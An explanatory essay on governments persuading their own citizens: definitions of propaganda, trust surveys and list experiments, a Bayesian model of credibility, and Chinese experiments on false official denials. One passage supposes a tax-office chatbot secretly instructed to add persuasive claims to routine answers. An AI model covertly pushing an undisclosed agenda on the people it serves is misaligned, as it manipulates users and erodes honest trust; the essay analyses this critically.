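# State persuasion of a country's own citizens and its long-run cost in trust

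## The question, the argument and the terms it needs

Governments try to persuade their own citizens as well as inform them. In the twentieth century they used posters, newsreels, radio, school lessons and planted newspaper articles for aims ranging from paying for a war to getting children vaccinated or keeping a ruling party in power. Writers on the subject usually call the dishonest part of this persuasion propaganda. Decades later, many citizens still did not believe some of the governments that had used it, and scholars disagree about how much of that disbelief the propaganda caused.

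The question matters now because governments can choose to use artificial intelligence (AI) to write their messages and answer their citizens' questions. These systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write fluently and hold a conversation. Instructing a chatbot built on such a model means giving it written directions that apply in every conversation, about its tone, the subjects it may discuss or the view it should promote. Users normally see the replies but not the directions.

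A pessimistic argument connects the history with the technology:

1. Persuasion campaigns caused lasting distrust of the states that ran them.
2. That distrust spread beyond the subject of the campaign.
3. Citizens would discover state persuasion by AI, and resent it, at least as often as they discovered and resented the older kind.
4. State persuasion by AI would therefore erode trust in public institutions.

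Any step in the argument could be wrong. Propaganda often leaves trust in a government unchanged or raises it, and a fair test has to give that evidence as much attention as cases where propaganda failed. The test also needs clearly defined terms, especially "propaganda".

### Persuasion, propaganda and concealment

A *persuasion campaign* is an organised effort by a government to change what its citizens believe or do, beyond giving them information. The term is neutral, as were some older definitions of propaganda. In a 1946 definition that appears in the Media Education Lab's *What is Propaganda?*, Bruce Lannes Smith and Harold Lasswell described propaganda as one means of inducing large numbers of people to act together, a description that would cover a blood drive.

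Philosophers have tried to define propaganda in the narrower, blameworthy sense, but the obvious definitions fail. Propaganda need not be false. In *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, Bonard, Contesi and Marques borrow the example of a national news service in wartime that reports a battle with light losses and ignores another with heavy ones. Every sentence is true, but listeners assume that the news covers what matters about the war, so they get a false picture of it. Propaganda need not stir the emotions either. Tobacco companies attacked the evidence on smoking and cancer with arguments that looked dry and scientific. Bonard and colleagues therefore defend Sheryl Tuttle Ross's 2002 definition of propaganda as an "epistemically defective" message, one that is false, misleading or unwarranted, used on behalf of a political institution or cause to persuade a socially significant group of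 people.

Ross later changed her mind and allowed for good propaganda, as did the philosopher Jason Stanley. Bonard and colleagues reply that the word would then no longer distinguish propaganda from public education or legitimate political argument. Using a separate neutral term makes this dispute much less important, because *propaganda* can then keep its bad sense of a persuasion campaign that selects, slants or invents facts to serve the sender's purpose.

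The word "selects" causes trouble because every message leaves something out. A workable test is whether the missing facts would change a sensible reader's mind about what the message urges. The answer is a matter of degree, and supporters of a policy will tend to find its omissions harmless.

In a *covert campaign*, the government hides its role or its purpose from the people it addresses. Concealment is distinct from lying, since a government can lie on a poster it signs or publish an accurate article anonymously.

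### Four cases

A vaccination reminder that gives a child's name, the date of the next dose and the clinic's address is information, even though the health service hopes the parents will act on it. If the service adds that nearly all the other families in the district have already come, it has begun a persuasion campaign, because it is appealing to the parents' wish to do as others do. The letter is still not propaganda if the claim is true and it omits nothing that would change a sensible parent's mind.

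A war-bond poster asks citizens to lend their government money for a war. When the treasury signs the poster, the campaign is open, because citizens can see who is asking and why. It can still be propaganda, depending on the picture and the words. A poster that states the interest rate and appeals to patriotism is only persuasion, while one that calls the bond a safe investment when the treasury privately expects inflation to erode its value is propaganda.

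The unsigned news film has a real precedent. In early 2004 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, sent television stations ready-made reports on a new law that added help with prescription drug costs. The facts come from GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2004), a legal decision by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. A public relations firm wrote the scripts and the agency approved them. In the English versions, a narrator paid by the government signed off with "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting." Forty stations in 33 markets broadcast at least some of the material, and one in Baton Rouge ran a whole report with the suggested introduction for its newsreader. The agency had told the stations where the film came from, but it included nothing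 in the film to tell viewers.

The GAO held that the agency had broken a ban on spending public money on propaganda because it had hidden its role from viewers. The agency objected that the films advocated nothing. The GAO answered that a violation does not require explicit advocacy, and that the same content would have been acceptable had viewers known its source. Two months later, the Justice Department's *Expenditure of Appropriated Funds for Informational Video News Releases* (2004) reached the opposite conclusion about the same films, which it considered informational. Congress settled the point in 2005 by requiring such films to include a clear notice that a federal agency had made or paid for them.

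The GAO also noted that the reports were favourable to the law and had notable omissions, so the film was a covert persuasion campaign and mild propaganda. A perfectly even-handed film would be harder to classify. By reasoning like the Justice Department's, it would be information and therefore not a campaign. But a ministry that pays a narrator to pose as a reporter is using the press's credibility to make its own statements easier to believe, which goes beyond giving information.

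The tax chatbot is an example of an *AI adviser*, a conversational AI system through which a public body answers citizens' questions. Suppose a tax office has instructed its adviser to add, whenever somebody asks for a payment date, that the tax pays for hospitals. Both the date and the remark are correct, but the instruction turns thousands of answers into an organised effort to win support for the tax, which makes it a persuasion campaign. It becomes propaganda if most of the revenue goes elsewhere and the chatbot never says so. The campaign is also covert, even though everybody knows whose chatbot it is, because a taxpayer who came for a date cannot tell that the office ordered the argument. The GAO's test concerns hidden sponsorship, so the chatbot would probably pass it. An *identity label*, a notice that the reader is dealing with an AI system, would not help the taxpayer much. The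 taxpayer would need an *intent disclosure*, a notice of what the office has told the system to make people believe or do.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the cost of a campaign

*Institutional trust* is people's expectation that public bodies will act competently, honestly and in their interest. Political scientists define it more or less demandingly. *Lustration and Transitional Justice* (David 2011), a study of how three formerly communist countries dealt with officials tainted by the old regime, compares two definitions. Hetherington defines trust by how a government measures up to what people think it ought to do. Newton defines it more modestly, as the belief that those in power will not deliberately harm us if they can avoid it, and will look after our interests if they can. David finds that Newton's definition captures the problem in countries whose people remember deliberate abuse.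 *Credibility* is narrower than institutional trust. It is how far people believe a particular source's statements, whether or not they support that source, so a voter can back a government and still doubt what its newspaper reports.

An institution is *trustworthy* if it deserves people's trust, whatever they think of it. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has done most to press the difference between trust and trustworthiness. In her BBC lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she argued that the aim should be to place trust with good judgement, which includes withholding it. Her later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, gives the example of the savers who gave their money to the swindler Bernard Madoff. They already trusted too much, so raising their trust further would not have helped them.

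A fall in trust can therefore be a loss or a correction. If a ministry lied about a war and citizens afterwards believe it less, they have corrected a mistake. If they then keep their children away from a clinic that has always been honest with them, the fall is a loss. Distrust that spreads from the subject of a campaign to other messages, services or institutions is called *spillover*. It is usually the harmful part of a fall in trust, but a lie by one ministry can be fair evidence about another when the same people run both. A campaign can also do harm by raising trust in a government that abuses its citizens, even though the rise would look like a success in an opinion poll.

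*Discovery* is the moment when citizens learn that an official message was false or had a hidden purpose. O'Neill gives a reason to expect some discoveries to damage trust more than others. A club secretary who sends out the wrong date for a meeting is irritating, but for O'Neill, a deceiver's intent to mislead damages trust. On this view, an honest forecast that fails should damage trust in a government less than an equally inaccurate lie, and experiments can test this prediction.

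The *trust cost* of a persuasion campaign is how much less institutional trust or credibility the government has than it would have had without the campaign. Suppose that the share of citizens who trust their government drops from 50% to 38% after a campaign fails, while in a similar country with no such campaign it drops from 50% to 45% over the same years. The trust cost is then about seven points, not twelve. A campaign can have a trust cost even while trust rises, if trust would have risen faster without it. The cost is negative if the campaign leaves trust higher than it would otherwise have been.

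### How researchers measure trust, and when people do not answer sincerely

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. In late 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mainly rich democracies, surveyed 33 of its member countries, largely through online panels, and published the results in *Drivers of trust over time* (2026). Respondents rated their trust in the national government from 0 to 10. On average, 40% reported high or moderately high trust (6 to 10), 43% reported low or no trust (0 to 4), and 15% chose the middle. In the countries that took part in all three rounds of the survey, the share with high or moderately high trust went from 43.2% in 2021 to 40.8% in 2023 and back to 42.7% in 2025. The average moved by about two points during a period that included the later part of a pandemic and a burst of inflation, so it would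 be very hard to detect the loss of trust from a single campaign in a series like this.

O'Neill doubts that survey answers show much about trust. People tell pollsters that they distrust many institutions whose services they keep using. Those who seriously distrust the water company boil their water or buy it bottled, and most people do neither. On this reasoning, the best evidence of trust is what people do when they have a real choice, such as whether they accept a voluntary vaccine. O'Neill concedes that behaviour proves little either way where nobody can opt out, as with much of what a state does.

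Surveys are also less reliable under a repressive government, because an honest answer may be dangerous. Political scientists try to get round this with a list experiment. They split respondents at random into two groups, show each group a list, and ask only how many items apply, never which. The lists are identical except that one contains an extra, sensitive item. If the group with the extra item averages 2.7 and the other averages 2.0, about 70% of people must hold the sensitive view, yet no individual has revealed whether they hold it.

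Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, ran a list experiment with 1,602 internet users in China in 2018. The ordinary list asked how many of four kinds of people respondents trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. The other list added the central government. Comparing answers to the two lists gave an estimate that 76.7% trusted the central government, while 90.4% said they did when asked directly. So people exaggerated their trust, but a large majority still trusted the central government. Fear was probably not the only reason for the exaggeration. Respondents who habitually adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust more than others did, which suggests that some were giving the polite answer.

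Because some people overstate their trust more than others, surveys can produce false findings about its causes. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) compares two national surveys in China, one that asked directly about trust in local officials and one that used a list. In the direct answers, the expansion of social welfare was associated with greater trust. In the list data, the relationship disappeared or reversed. Direct questions gave estimates closer to the list results when Li and colleagues followed the same individuals over time or compared people on either side of a cut-off, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

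The list method has its own bias. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues used lists in Russia between late 2020 and mid-2022 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at 10 to 20 points below the opinion polls. Placebo experiments showed that the method itself probably lowered the estimates. True support presumably lies between the two figures, but its exact level is unknown.

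When a dictatorship falls, people can say what they think, and measured trust may drop for that reason alone. Anyone who compares surveys from before and after the fall will then count old distrust as new, and overstate how much trust people lost by discovering the propaganda.

### What would count as evidence

Comparing heavily propagandised countries with others cannot establish that persuasion campaigns caused lasting distrust. David lists abuses of power, pervasive secrecy and a lack of accountability as typical of autocracies, and scholars regard all of them as obstacles to trust. The states with the most propaganda usually had the most of these as well. It would be better to compare people who were alike in nearly everything except exposure, such as neighbours on either side of the limit of a transmitter's range, or pupils who left school just before and just after a change in the curriculum.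 Lower trust in the state among the more exposed group decades later would support the claim, while equal or higher trust would weaken it.

The argument is also weaker if the audience never believed the propaganda, because people who weren't deceived can't lose trust by discovering a deception. Pomerantsev, Lansberg-Rodríguez and colleagues (2015), in *The New Authoritarians*, describe two studies that suggest this happens. Lisa Wedeen found Syrians in the 1990s repeating that President Hafez al-Assad was the country's greatest pharmacist, and concluded that the claim was meant to be absurd, since it showed that the regime could make people say anything. Haifeng Huang analysed 1,250 responses from students at a leading Chinese university and found that those who attended propaganda courses might not think the government good but did think it strong. Propaganda of this kind may still breed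 contempt, but through humiliation or fear, and it is much less clear that a polite tax chatbot would have the same effect.

On spillover, David reports that a number of scholars have warned that endemic distrust under an old regime may carry over to the democratic state that replaces it. This is a warning rather than a measured effect. Evidence for spillover would be a fall in the use of an unrelated service, such as vaccination or the courts, among people who had learned of a deception, with no such fall among similar people who had not. Distrust confined to the ministry responsible would be evidence against it. The OECD finds that people trust the police, the courts and the civil service more than the national government, so they do distinguish between institutions. This doesn't rule out spillover, because a scandal that lowered trust in every institution by the same amount would leave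 those gaps unchanged.

Whether citizens would discover state persuasion by AI and whether they would resent it are separate questions. Past discoveries are a poor guide to how often discovery happens, because historians can study only the covert campaigns that came out. As O'Neill observes, nobody knows how much untrustworthy action goes undetected. Useful evidence would include how often and how quickly journalists, auditors, former employees or ordinary users uncover a chatbot's instructions. To study resentment, researchers can reveal a chatbot's purpose to some participants, chosen at random, and compare how far the two groups trust the body behind it. The argument would be much weaker if people learned of such instructions and did not mind, or if the instructions usually stayed secret, although in that case the government would keep trust it did not deserve.

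The three preceding claims are not enough to show that AI persuasion would erode institutional trust. Citizens would also have to blame the government rather than the company that built the model. The damage would have to outweigh the goodwill that a useful service earns, and the OECD reports that satisfaction with administrative services is an important driver of trust at every level of government. The most direct evidence would compare trust before and after citizens discovered such persuasion, both where the discovery happened and in similar places where it did not. The conclusion could still be true if the historical claims are false, because a chatbot that answers each citizen privately may provoke people in ways that posters did not.

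## How a government spends its credibility

To work out how much trust a government should lose when a falsehood is discovered, economists treat credibility as a reputation that a speaker builds by giving reliable information and can later use up by lying. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Assurances of honesty do not help, since a dishonest adviser would offer them too. An adviser becomes credible only through actions, by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services.

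The same logic gives an adviser with bad motives a reason to tell the truth for a time. Each accurate report makes the next one more persuasive, and the adviser can wait until a lie is worth telling. Sobel describes when an adviser benefits from choosing to "cash in" on a reputation. A health ministry that has been right about a dozen small matters can mislead the public about a large one because its earlier accuracy leads people to believe it.

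### An audience that knows the rule

Persuasion does not have to use up credibility. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a speaker whose audience knows exactly how the speaker has arranged the evidence. In its example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no evidence she acquits everybody. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the full result.

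A perfectly accurate investigation would lead the judge to convict 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 people are innocent, but an even chance of guilt is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

Even so, the judge's beliefs are right on average. Her belief in guilt rises from 30% to 50% for 60 defendants and falls to zero for the other 40, so the average is still 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this fixed average is the only limit on what a speaker can do to the beliefs of an audience that reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the judge later learns that somebody she convicted was innocent, she has no reason to trust the prosecutor's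 reports less, because she already expected half of those convictions to be wrong.

All this assumes that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal a result once he has it. A national statistics office that publishes its methods in advance is in roughly that position, since it chooses what to measure but cannot easily change the answer. A ministry's press office has much more freedom. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers the cases in between by defining credibility as the probability that an official report is free of the leader's influence. In one of its examples, a firm reads a central bank's report and decides how much to invest without knowing whether the leader dictated it. If credibility is one, the firm is in the same position as the judge. If it is lower, the firm also has to consider that the report may be the leader's.

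Citizens usually have to infer the rule behind a government's messages from how past messages turned out. If the government disclosed its intent, they would know the rule, and the campaign would be closer to the courtroom example.

### A worked example

Suppose a ministry announces whether new products are safe. Before any announcement, citizens think a product is safe with probability 0.7 and that their government is *candid*, meaning that it reports what it believes, with probability 0.8. A candid government still makes mistakes, and calls 10% of unsafe products safe. Otherwise the government is *strategic*, meaning that it wants people to buy the product whether or not it is safe, and it calls 90% of unsafe products safe. Both kinds say "safe" when the product is safe.

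The ministry says "safe". To judge how much that is worth, citizens need the chance of hearing it about an unsafe product:

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

They would hear "safe" about every safe product, so their belief that this one is safe becomes:

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.26) = 0.7 ÷ 0.778 ≈ 0.90

The announcement has lifted belief from 70% to about 90%. Then people fall ill, and everybody learns that the product was unsafe. The candid government accounted for only 0.08 of the 0.26 chance of a false "safe", so the belief that the government is candid drops to 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31%. Citizens now put the chance that the ministry would call an unsafe product "safe" at 0.31 × 0.1 + 0.69 × 0.9, or about 0.65. When the ministry says "safe" about the next product, their belief in its safety rises from 70% to only 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.65), or about 78%.

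Before the falsehood, the odds that the government was candid were 4 to 1. The discovery lowered them to 4 to 9, because a strategic government is nine times as likely as a candid one to call an unsafe product safe (90% against 10%). If the next product is safe and the ministry says so, the odds stay at 4 to 9 and no trust is restored, because both kinds of government would have said the same.

An admission repairs the damage. When a product is unsafe, a candid government says so 90% of the time and a strategic one 10% of the time, so one admission multiplies the odds that the government is candid by nine, from 4 to 9 back to 4 to 1. Belief in its candour returns to 80%.

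| What citizens have learned | Belief that the government is candid | Belief that the next product is safe, once the ministry says so |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 90% |
| One falsehood | 31% | 78% |
| One falsehood, then a true reassurance | 31% | 78% |
| One falsehood, then one admission | 80% | 90% |
| Two falsehoods | 5% | 73% |
| The government is certainly strategic | 0% | 72% |
| The government is certainly candid | 100% | 96% |

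The last two rows show the value of a reputation. A government that everybody knew to be strategic could raise belief only from 70% to 72%, while a strategic government that citizens think is probably honest can raise it to 90%. The extra 18 points are the credibility it can spend, and it has them only because citizens think most governments in its position would be honest.

How much the loss matters depends on how sure people must be before they act. If they buy a product only when they are at least 85% sure of it, the fall from 90% to 78% ends all sales. If 75% is enough for them, the first discovery does not visibly affect sales, though a second would.

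Credibility also can't recover until the government has bad news to report. A truthful government that took office after a scandal would stay at 31% for as long as it had only safe products to report. Citizens can therefore reasonably suspect an honest successor for years if they see it as a continuation of the old government.

The fall to 31% also depends heavily on the 10% rate of honest error. If citizens thought a candid government never made mistakes, one false "safe" would prove that theirs was strategic, and no later admission could change their minds, because multiplying odds of zero by nine still gives zero. If they thought honest tests missed 30% of dangers, the same false "safe" would lower belief in the government's candour only to 57%. In this calculation, O'Neill's distinction between an honest mistake and an intention to mislead is a difference in probabilities. A ministry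 can protect some of its credibility by saying in advance how often its tests fail.

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to speakers whose information is imperfect, such as insiders and financial gurus who make announcements about asset prices. Because an honest forecaster is sometimes wrong, the public has trouble telling a lie from an error, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

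### What the model leaves out

Real people may not weigh the evidence so evenly. In research on nuclear energy, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that negative events had a much greater effect on reported trust than positive ones. Under what he called the asymmetry principle, trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he argued that technological and social changes systematically destroy trust, and that the resulting quarrels over risk do not come from public ignorance or irrationality.

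Some of that asymmetry would appear even if citizens were perfectly rational. In the worked example, a falsehood cuts the odds that the government is candid to a ninth, while a true reassurance leaves them unchanged. The principle goes further than the model only if people also discount good evidence that ought to count, such as an admission. If citizens gave the falsehood twice its proper weight, as though they had caught the government twice, their belief in its candour would fall to about 5%, and one admission would raise it only to 31%.

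Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry when they questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They also asked how far existing beliefs could account for it, since someone who already dislikes the technology may find bad news about it more convincing. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, of how far trust persists after people receive new information. People's initial trust mattered, as did whether the news was good or bad. These surveys do show the asymmetry, but its size is not fixed, so a government could not use it to predict exactly how much trust a lie would lose. A Chinese experiment on false official denials comes closer to the situation in the model.

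Bayes' rule can account for part of the effect of party loyalty. If supporters of the ruling party start out 95% sure that the government is candid and opponents only 50% sure, the same falsehood lowers the supporters' confidence to 68% and the opponents' to 10%. But supporters may also refuse to accept that the statement was false, or decide that any government would have made the mistake, and opponents may treat an honest error as a lie. The model doesn't cover these disagreements about the evidence, because it assumes that everyone sees the same event and agrees on how likely each kind of government was to cause it.

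The model's biggest simplification is its assumption that citizens learn the truth. Often they never do, or they learn it after everybody has stopped caring. The strategic government then keeps nearly all of its credibility. It loses a little because it says "safe" more often than a candid government would, so hearing the word makes citizens slightly more suspicious even before they know the facts, and their belief that the government is candid slips from 80% to 75%. If the product proves safe, belief returns to 80%. If nobody ever finds out, the suspicion remains, and after five such reassurances about different products belief is down to 49%. A press that prints only good news can lose its readers' belief in the same way, without anyone catching it in a particular lie. This happens only if readers notice that bad news is missing, and many people do not follow official statements that closely.

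The example also fixes the strategic government's behaviour in advance, whereas Sobel's dishonest adviser adapts. If admissions restore credibility, a strategic government will make some, preferably about minor failures. Suppose citizens come to believe that strategic governments admit half of their minor failures. Such an admission is then only 1.8 times as likely from a candid government as from a strategic one, and it would raise citizens' belief that the government is candid from 31% to 44%, instead of to 80%. Admissions that hurt a government should do more to restore its credibility than harmless ones. *Promises, Promises*, a paper on economic reform, applies similar reasoning to governments that feign interest in reform because foreign assistance depends on it. Investors can't tell these governments from genuine reformers by their words, but the pace of a government's reforms can reveal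 its intentions.

An admission may also reduce trust because institutional trust includes an expectation of competence, and a ministry that announces a dangerous product may look honest but incompetent. The 80% in the example measures only belief in the government's honesty.

### Why officials overspend

In Sobel's theory, the same adviser builds a reputation, exploits it and then has to manage without it. But ministers, agencies and successive governments all share a state's credibility, so an official who lies today may have little reason to care how much is left.

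Suppose a false reassurance brings a government a benefit worth 10 this year, in sales, tax revenue or votes. Once people discover the lie, they cooperate less with official advice, and the state loses 3 a year for ten years, leaving it 20 worse off overall. A minister who expects to leave in two years counts only 6 of the 30 lost and comes out ahead by 4. If half of the yearly loss falls on other ministries, whose warnings people have also stopped heeding, the minister counts only 3. If the truth emerges after the minister has left, the minister counts none of the loss.

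A known leaving date weakens an official's reasons to be honest. On the last day in office, a purely selfish official has no reputation left to protect, so citizens should expect a lie. That gives the official less reason to be honest the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. Economists studying whether policymakers would keep their promises about inflation met this problem in the 1980s. One solution was to assume, as Sobel also did, that citizens are unsure of an official's motives. If they think the official may be honest, even a dishonest one has a reputation to protect for most of the term.

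Xi Jinping (2015) describes a similar temptation in *做焦裕禄式的县委书记*, a collection of speeches whose title urges county Party secretaries to follow the example of Jiao Yulu, a model official. China's president told the secretaries that most of them served for only a few years, so some decided to launch showy projects to display their achievements and help them win promotion. He complained that a county that redraws its plans every few years gets nothing done. Xi was concerned more with showy projects than with false statements, but the incentive is the same, because the official takes the credit and moves on before the consequences are clear.

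Several things discourage a government from overspending its credibility. A political party wants to win elections after its present ministers have retired, and career civil servants have to work with the public for decades. An independent press or auditor can expose a lie sooner, so more of the damage falls on whoever told it. Under the reputation model, overspending should be worst where terms are short, nobody checks official claims, and many agencies share one reputation, but the model is not evidence that officials behave this way. Each additional message also adds a chance of discovery, and AI makes messages cheap to produce.

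### The Tacitus trap

Chinese writers call the point at which a government has no credibility left the "Tacitus trap". Pan Zhichang, a professor at Nanjing University, introduced the term in a 2007 book about classic Chinese novels to help explain why successive dynasties declined. He described emperors whose unlimited power fed unlimited appetites, so that taxation and corruption increased each other until society collapsed. The name comes from the Roman historian Tacitus. The emperor Galba had two commanders put to death, Romans took both executions badly, and Tacitus remarked that once a ruler becomes unpopular, "all his acts, be they good or bad, tell against him".

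The idea became famous when Xi used it on 18 March 2014, in a speech to Party officials in Lankao county. He said that when public authority loses its credibility, society will judge it negatively whatever it says or does. He told the officials that the Party had not reached that point, but that its problems were serious and that reaching it would endanger the Party's hold on power. Xi argued that economic growth had not brought the Party closer to the people. He blamed the distance mainly on the conduct of officials who no longer cared enough about ordinary citizens, and did not blame propaganda.

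A hostile commentary in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, objected that no expert on Tacitus had heard of the trap and that the quotations were invented. This is half right. Tacitus did make the remark about Galba, but he was commenting on one unpopular emperor and offered no general theory of how governments lose credibility. That theory is Pan's and needs its own support.

The reputation model supports this idea less than one might expect. In the example, a government that everyone knows to be strategic can still raise citizens' belief that a product is safe from 70% to 72% by saying "safe", and saying so never lowers that belief. When it says "unsafe", citizens believe it completely, because neither a candid nor a strategic government would say that about a safe product. A government with no reputation left can therefore do little to reassure citizens, but its warnings are still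 fully believed. It can also recover its reputation as long as citizens allow even a small chance that it is candid.

Different assumptions bring the model closer to the trap. If citizens suspect that the government also invents dangers, perhaps to keep people indoors or justify new police powers, they discount its warnings as well as its reassurances. Reassurance can even backfire. Suppose a ministry always says "safe" when there is a danger, but comments on only half of the products that are safe. Hearing "safe" then lowers citizens' confidence in a product's safety from 70% to about 54%, because the ministry is more likely to speak when something is wrong. This reasoning does not depend on hostility, and the ministry could change people's minds by routinely commenting on every product. The model does not cover unpopular acts, such as Galba's executions, where people may know the facts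 and simply dislike the ruler.

The early weeks of Covid-19 in Wuhan seem to be a clear case of a government losing credibility. According to The Diplomat's *Wuhan Coronavirus and the Tacitus Trap* (2020), the city government fell silent from 6 to 17 January, while local political meetings took place, and the police arrested eight people for spreading misinformation about the virus. On 20 January a well-known lung specialist, Zhong Nanshan, revealed signs that the virus was passing from person to person. The public grew angrier when the mayor later confirmed that five million people had left the city, and an offer to resign won no sympathy. According to the article, the damage to trust might spread to local governments across China.

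The mayor's candour came too late to count as an admission in the model's sense. By then a strategic government would have had to concede the facts roughly as readily as a candid one, so the concession was weak evidence of which kind of government Wuhan had. Ordinary updating is enough to explain why it did no good, without invoking a trap. The article is also a commentary written while the outbreak was still spreading, and it relies on reactions on social media, where angry people are the most likely to post.

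China's national government was not in such a trap either four years after Xi's warning, since Nicholson and Huang's list experiment found that a large majority of internet users still trusted it. Trust in the county governments Xi was addressing could have been much lower.

Xi's own remedy was a visible change in how officials behaved. He warned against crying wolf, meaning announcing one clean-up after another until nobody took them seriously, and compared the campaign to an old story about a minister of the ancient state of Qin. The minister wanted people to believe in his new laws, so he offered a reward to anyone who would carry a pole from one city gate to another, and paid the man who did it. Keeping a strange promise in public is better evidence that a government keeps its word than another assurance is. By Sobel's reasoning it is still fairly weak evidence, because the reward was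 small compared with what a government could gain by breaking a larger promise later.

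## What happens when people discover that an official message was false

Under the reputation model, a government caught in a falsehood loses credibility, so people are less likely to believe its next statement. Real events rarely isolate this effect, because people tend to discover a falsehood at the same time as other bad news. People in Wuhan who learned that officials had kept quiet about the virus were also living through the epidemic. Researchers have therefore simulated such discoveries in survey experiments, or looked for places where some citizens could check the official story and others could not.

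### A denial that turned out to be false

Governments often dismiss an awkward report as a rumour and later have to admit it was true. In February 2012 Wang Lijun, a Chinese vice mayor and aide to a contender for the country's top leadership, fled to a US consulate. His city's government said he was having a "vacation-style treatment" for his health, and Chinese internet users immediately mocked the phrase. In *When "Fake News" Becomes Real*, Wang and Huang (2021) used a survey experiment in China to measure how much such a denial harms the government that issues it.

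One experiment used a rumour about the rules for registering cars. According to the website Big Think, one group saw only the rumour, a second saw the government's denial, and a third learned that the rumour had been true. People who saw the denial believed the rumour less than people who saw only the rumour. Among those who learned the rumour was true, belief in the rumour rose and belief in the denial fell. They were also slightly less satisfied with how the government handled car registration.

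Three weeks later, Wang and Huang surveyed the third group again, along with new participants. Everybody saw a rumour followed by an official denial. The people who had earlier learned of the false denial were much less likely to believe the new one, and they were less satisfied with the government. Three weeks is a long time for a short text to affect people. The influence of a negative political advertisement, for example, tends to fade within days.

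The result fits the reputation model, but the second denial resembled the first, so the experiment shows only that distrust carries over to the next statement of the same kind. It does not show whether distrust spreads to other subjects, such as vaccines or the courts. The follow-up is also a weaker comparison than the original survey, because people who agree to come back may differ from newcomers, and those who had already seen one denial disproved in a survey may have expected the researchers to do it again.

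### False good news

A government that exaggerates its successes may fare differently from one that denies a rumour. In *Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*, Xiang and Neo (2024) studied 2,186 Chinese citizens recruited through an online survey platform in June 2021. About half read about the economy and the rest about air pollution. On each topic, a control group read neutral information, a second group also read good news from the central government, and a third read the good news and then a correction.

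In the economy scenario, the good news was the official growth rate for 2016, 6.7%, which the statistics bureau had presented as evidence of strong momentum. The correction cited economists at the University of Chicago and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and added that central inspectors and local officials had denounced the falsification of growth data in the north-east. The other scenario used the official 2014 figure for fine-particle pollution in Beijing, 85.9 micrograms per cubic metre, which was 4% lower than the year before. Researchers at Peking University had put it at 98.57, about 15% higher. Participants then gave ratings from 0 to 100.

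| Rating, in points out of 100 | Good news compared with control | Corrected compared with uncorrected good news | Corrected good news compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the economy | +8.7 | −3.3 | +5.4 |
| Support for the government (economy) | +6.6 | −2.6 | +4.1 |
| Truthfulness of official economic data | not asked | −4.3 | not asked |
| State of the air | +9.0 | −4.1 | +5.0 |
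| Support for the government (air) | +9.6 | −2.6 | +7.0 |
| Truthfulness of official air data | not asked | −4.0 | not asked |

The correction made people see official data as less truthful, but most of the gain in support remained. Support fell by 2.6 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in both scenarios, so the true loss may be small or zero. If support is a fair proxy for trust, the false good news raised trust overall, even after the correction.

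Xiang and Neo did not ask the control group how truthful official data were, because that group had read no official claim. The 4.3-point drop therefore measures only the correction's effect on people who had just read the good news. It doesn't show whether official data ended up more or less credible than they would have been with no announcement.

Some of the support may also have been politeness. Communist Party members were overrepresented in the sample, so Xiang and Neo looked separately at non-members. In the economy scenario, non-members' support after the correction was an estimated 3.7 points above the control group's, close to the 4.1 points for the whole sample. Because this gap was not statistically significant, Xiang and Neo conclude that support had returned to the control level. The result doesn't establish that, since the smaller group made the estimate less certain. In the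 air scenario, non-members' support stayed clearly above the control group's, by 6 points.

### Do the two experiments conflict?

Studies by Wang and Huang and by Xiang and Neo both found that people who learned an official message was false put less faith in official statements. The studies seem to disagree about attitudes to the government, but much of the difference comes from the choice of comparison. Wang and Huang found lower support among people who discovered that an official denial was false than among people who had not discovered this. Xiang and Neo also found lower support among people who read good news and its correction than among people who read the good news uncorrected. Support stayed high only in comparison with people who never read the good news.

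The two experiments also asked about different attitudes. Satisfaction with car registration is a judgement on one service, and a frustrated driver can still support the national leadership. People often keep supporting a source they believe less. *Do People Value More Informative News?* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2020), which had more than 15,000 American respondents, found that demand for a news outlet did not fall among people who came to think it was more likely to make false claims. They evidently wanted something besides accuracy, and supporters of a government may likewise want reassurance.

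Timing could matter more than either of these. Participants in Xiang and Neo's pilot finished the entire survey in about two minutes, so their ratings reflect how they felt moments after reading. If the 6.6-point lift from the good news shrank to one point within three weeks while the 2.6-point penalty for being caught persisted, support would be 1.6 points below the control group's. The penalty might instead fade first. Xiang and Neo did not survey their participants again, so we can't tell from their experiment which happens.

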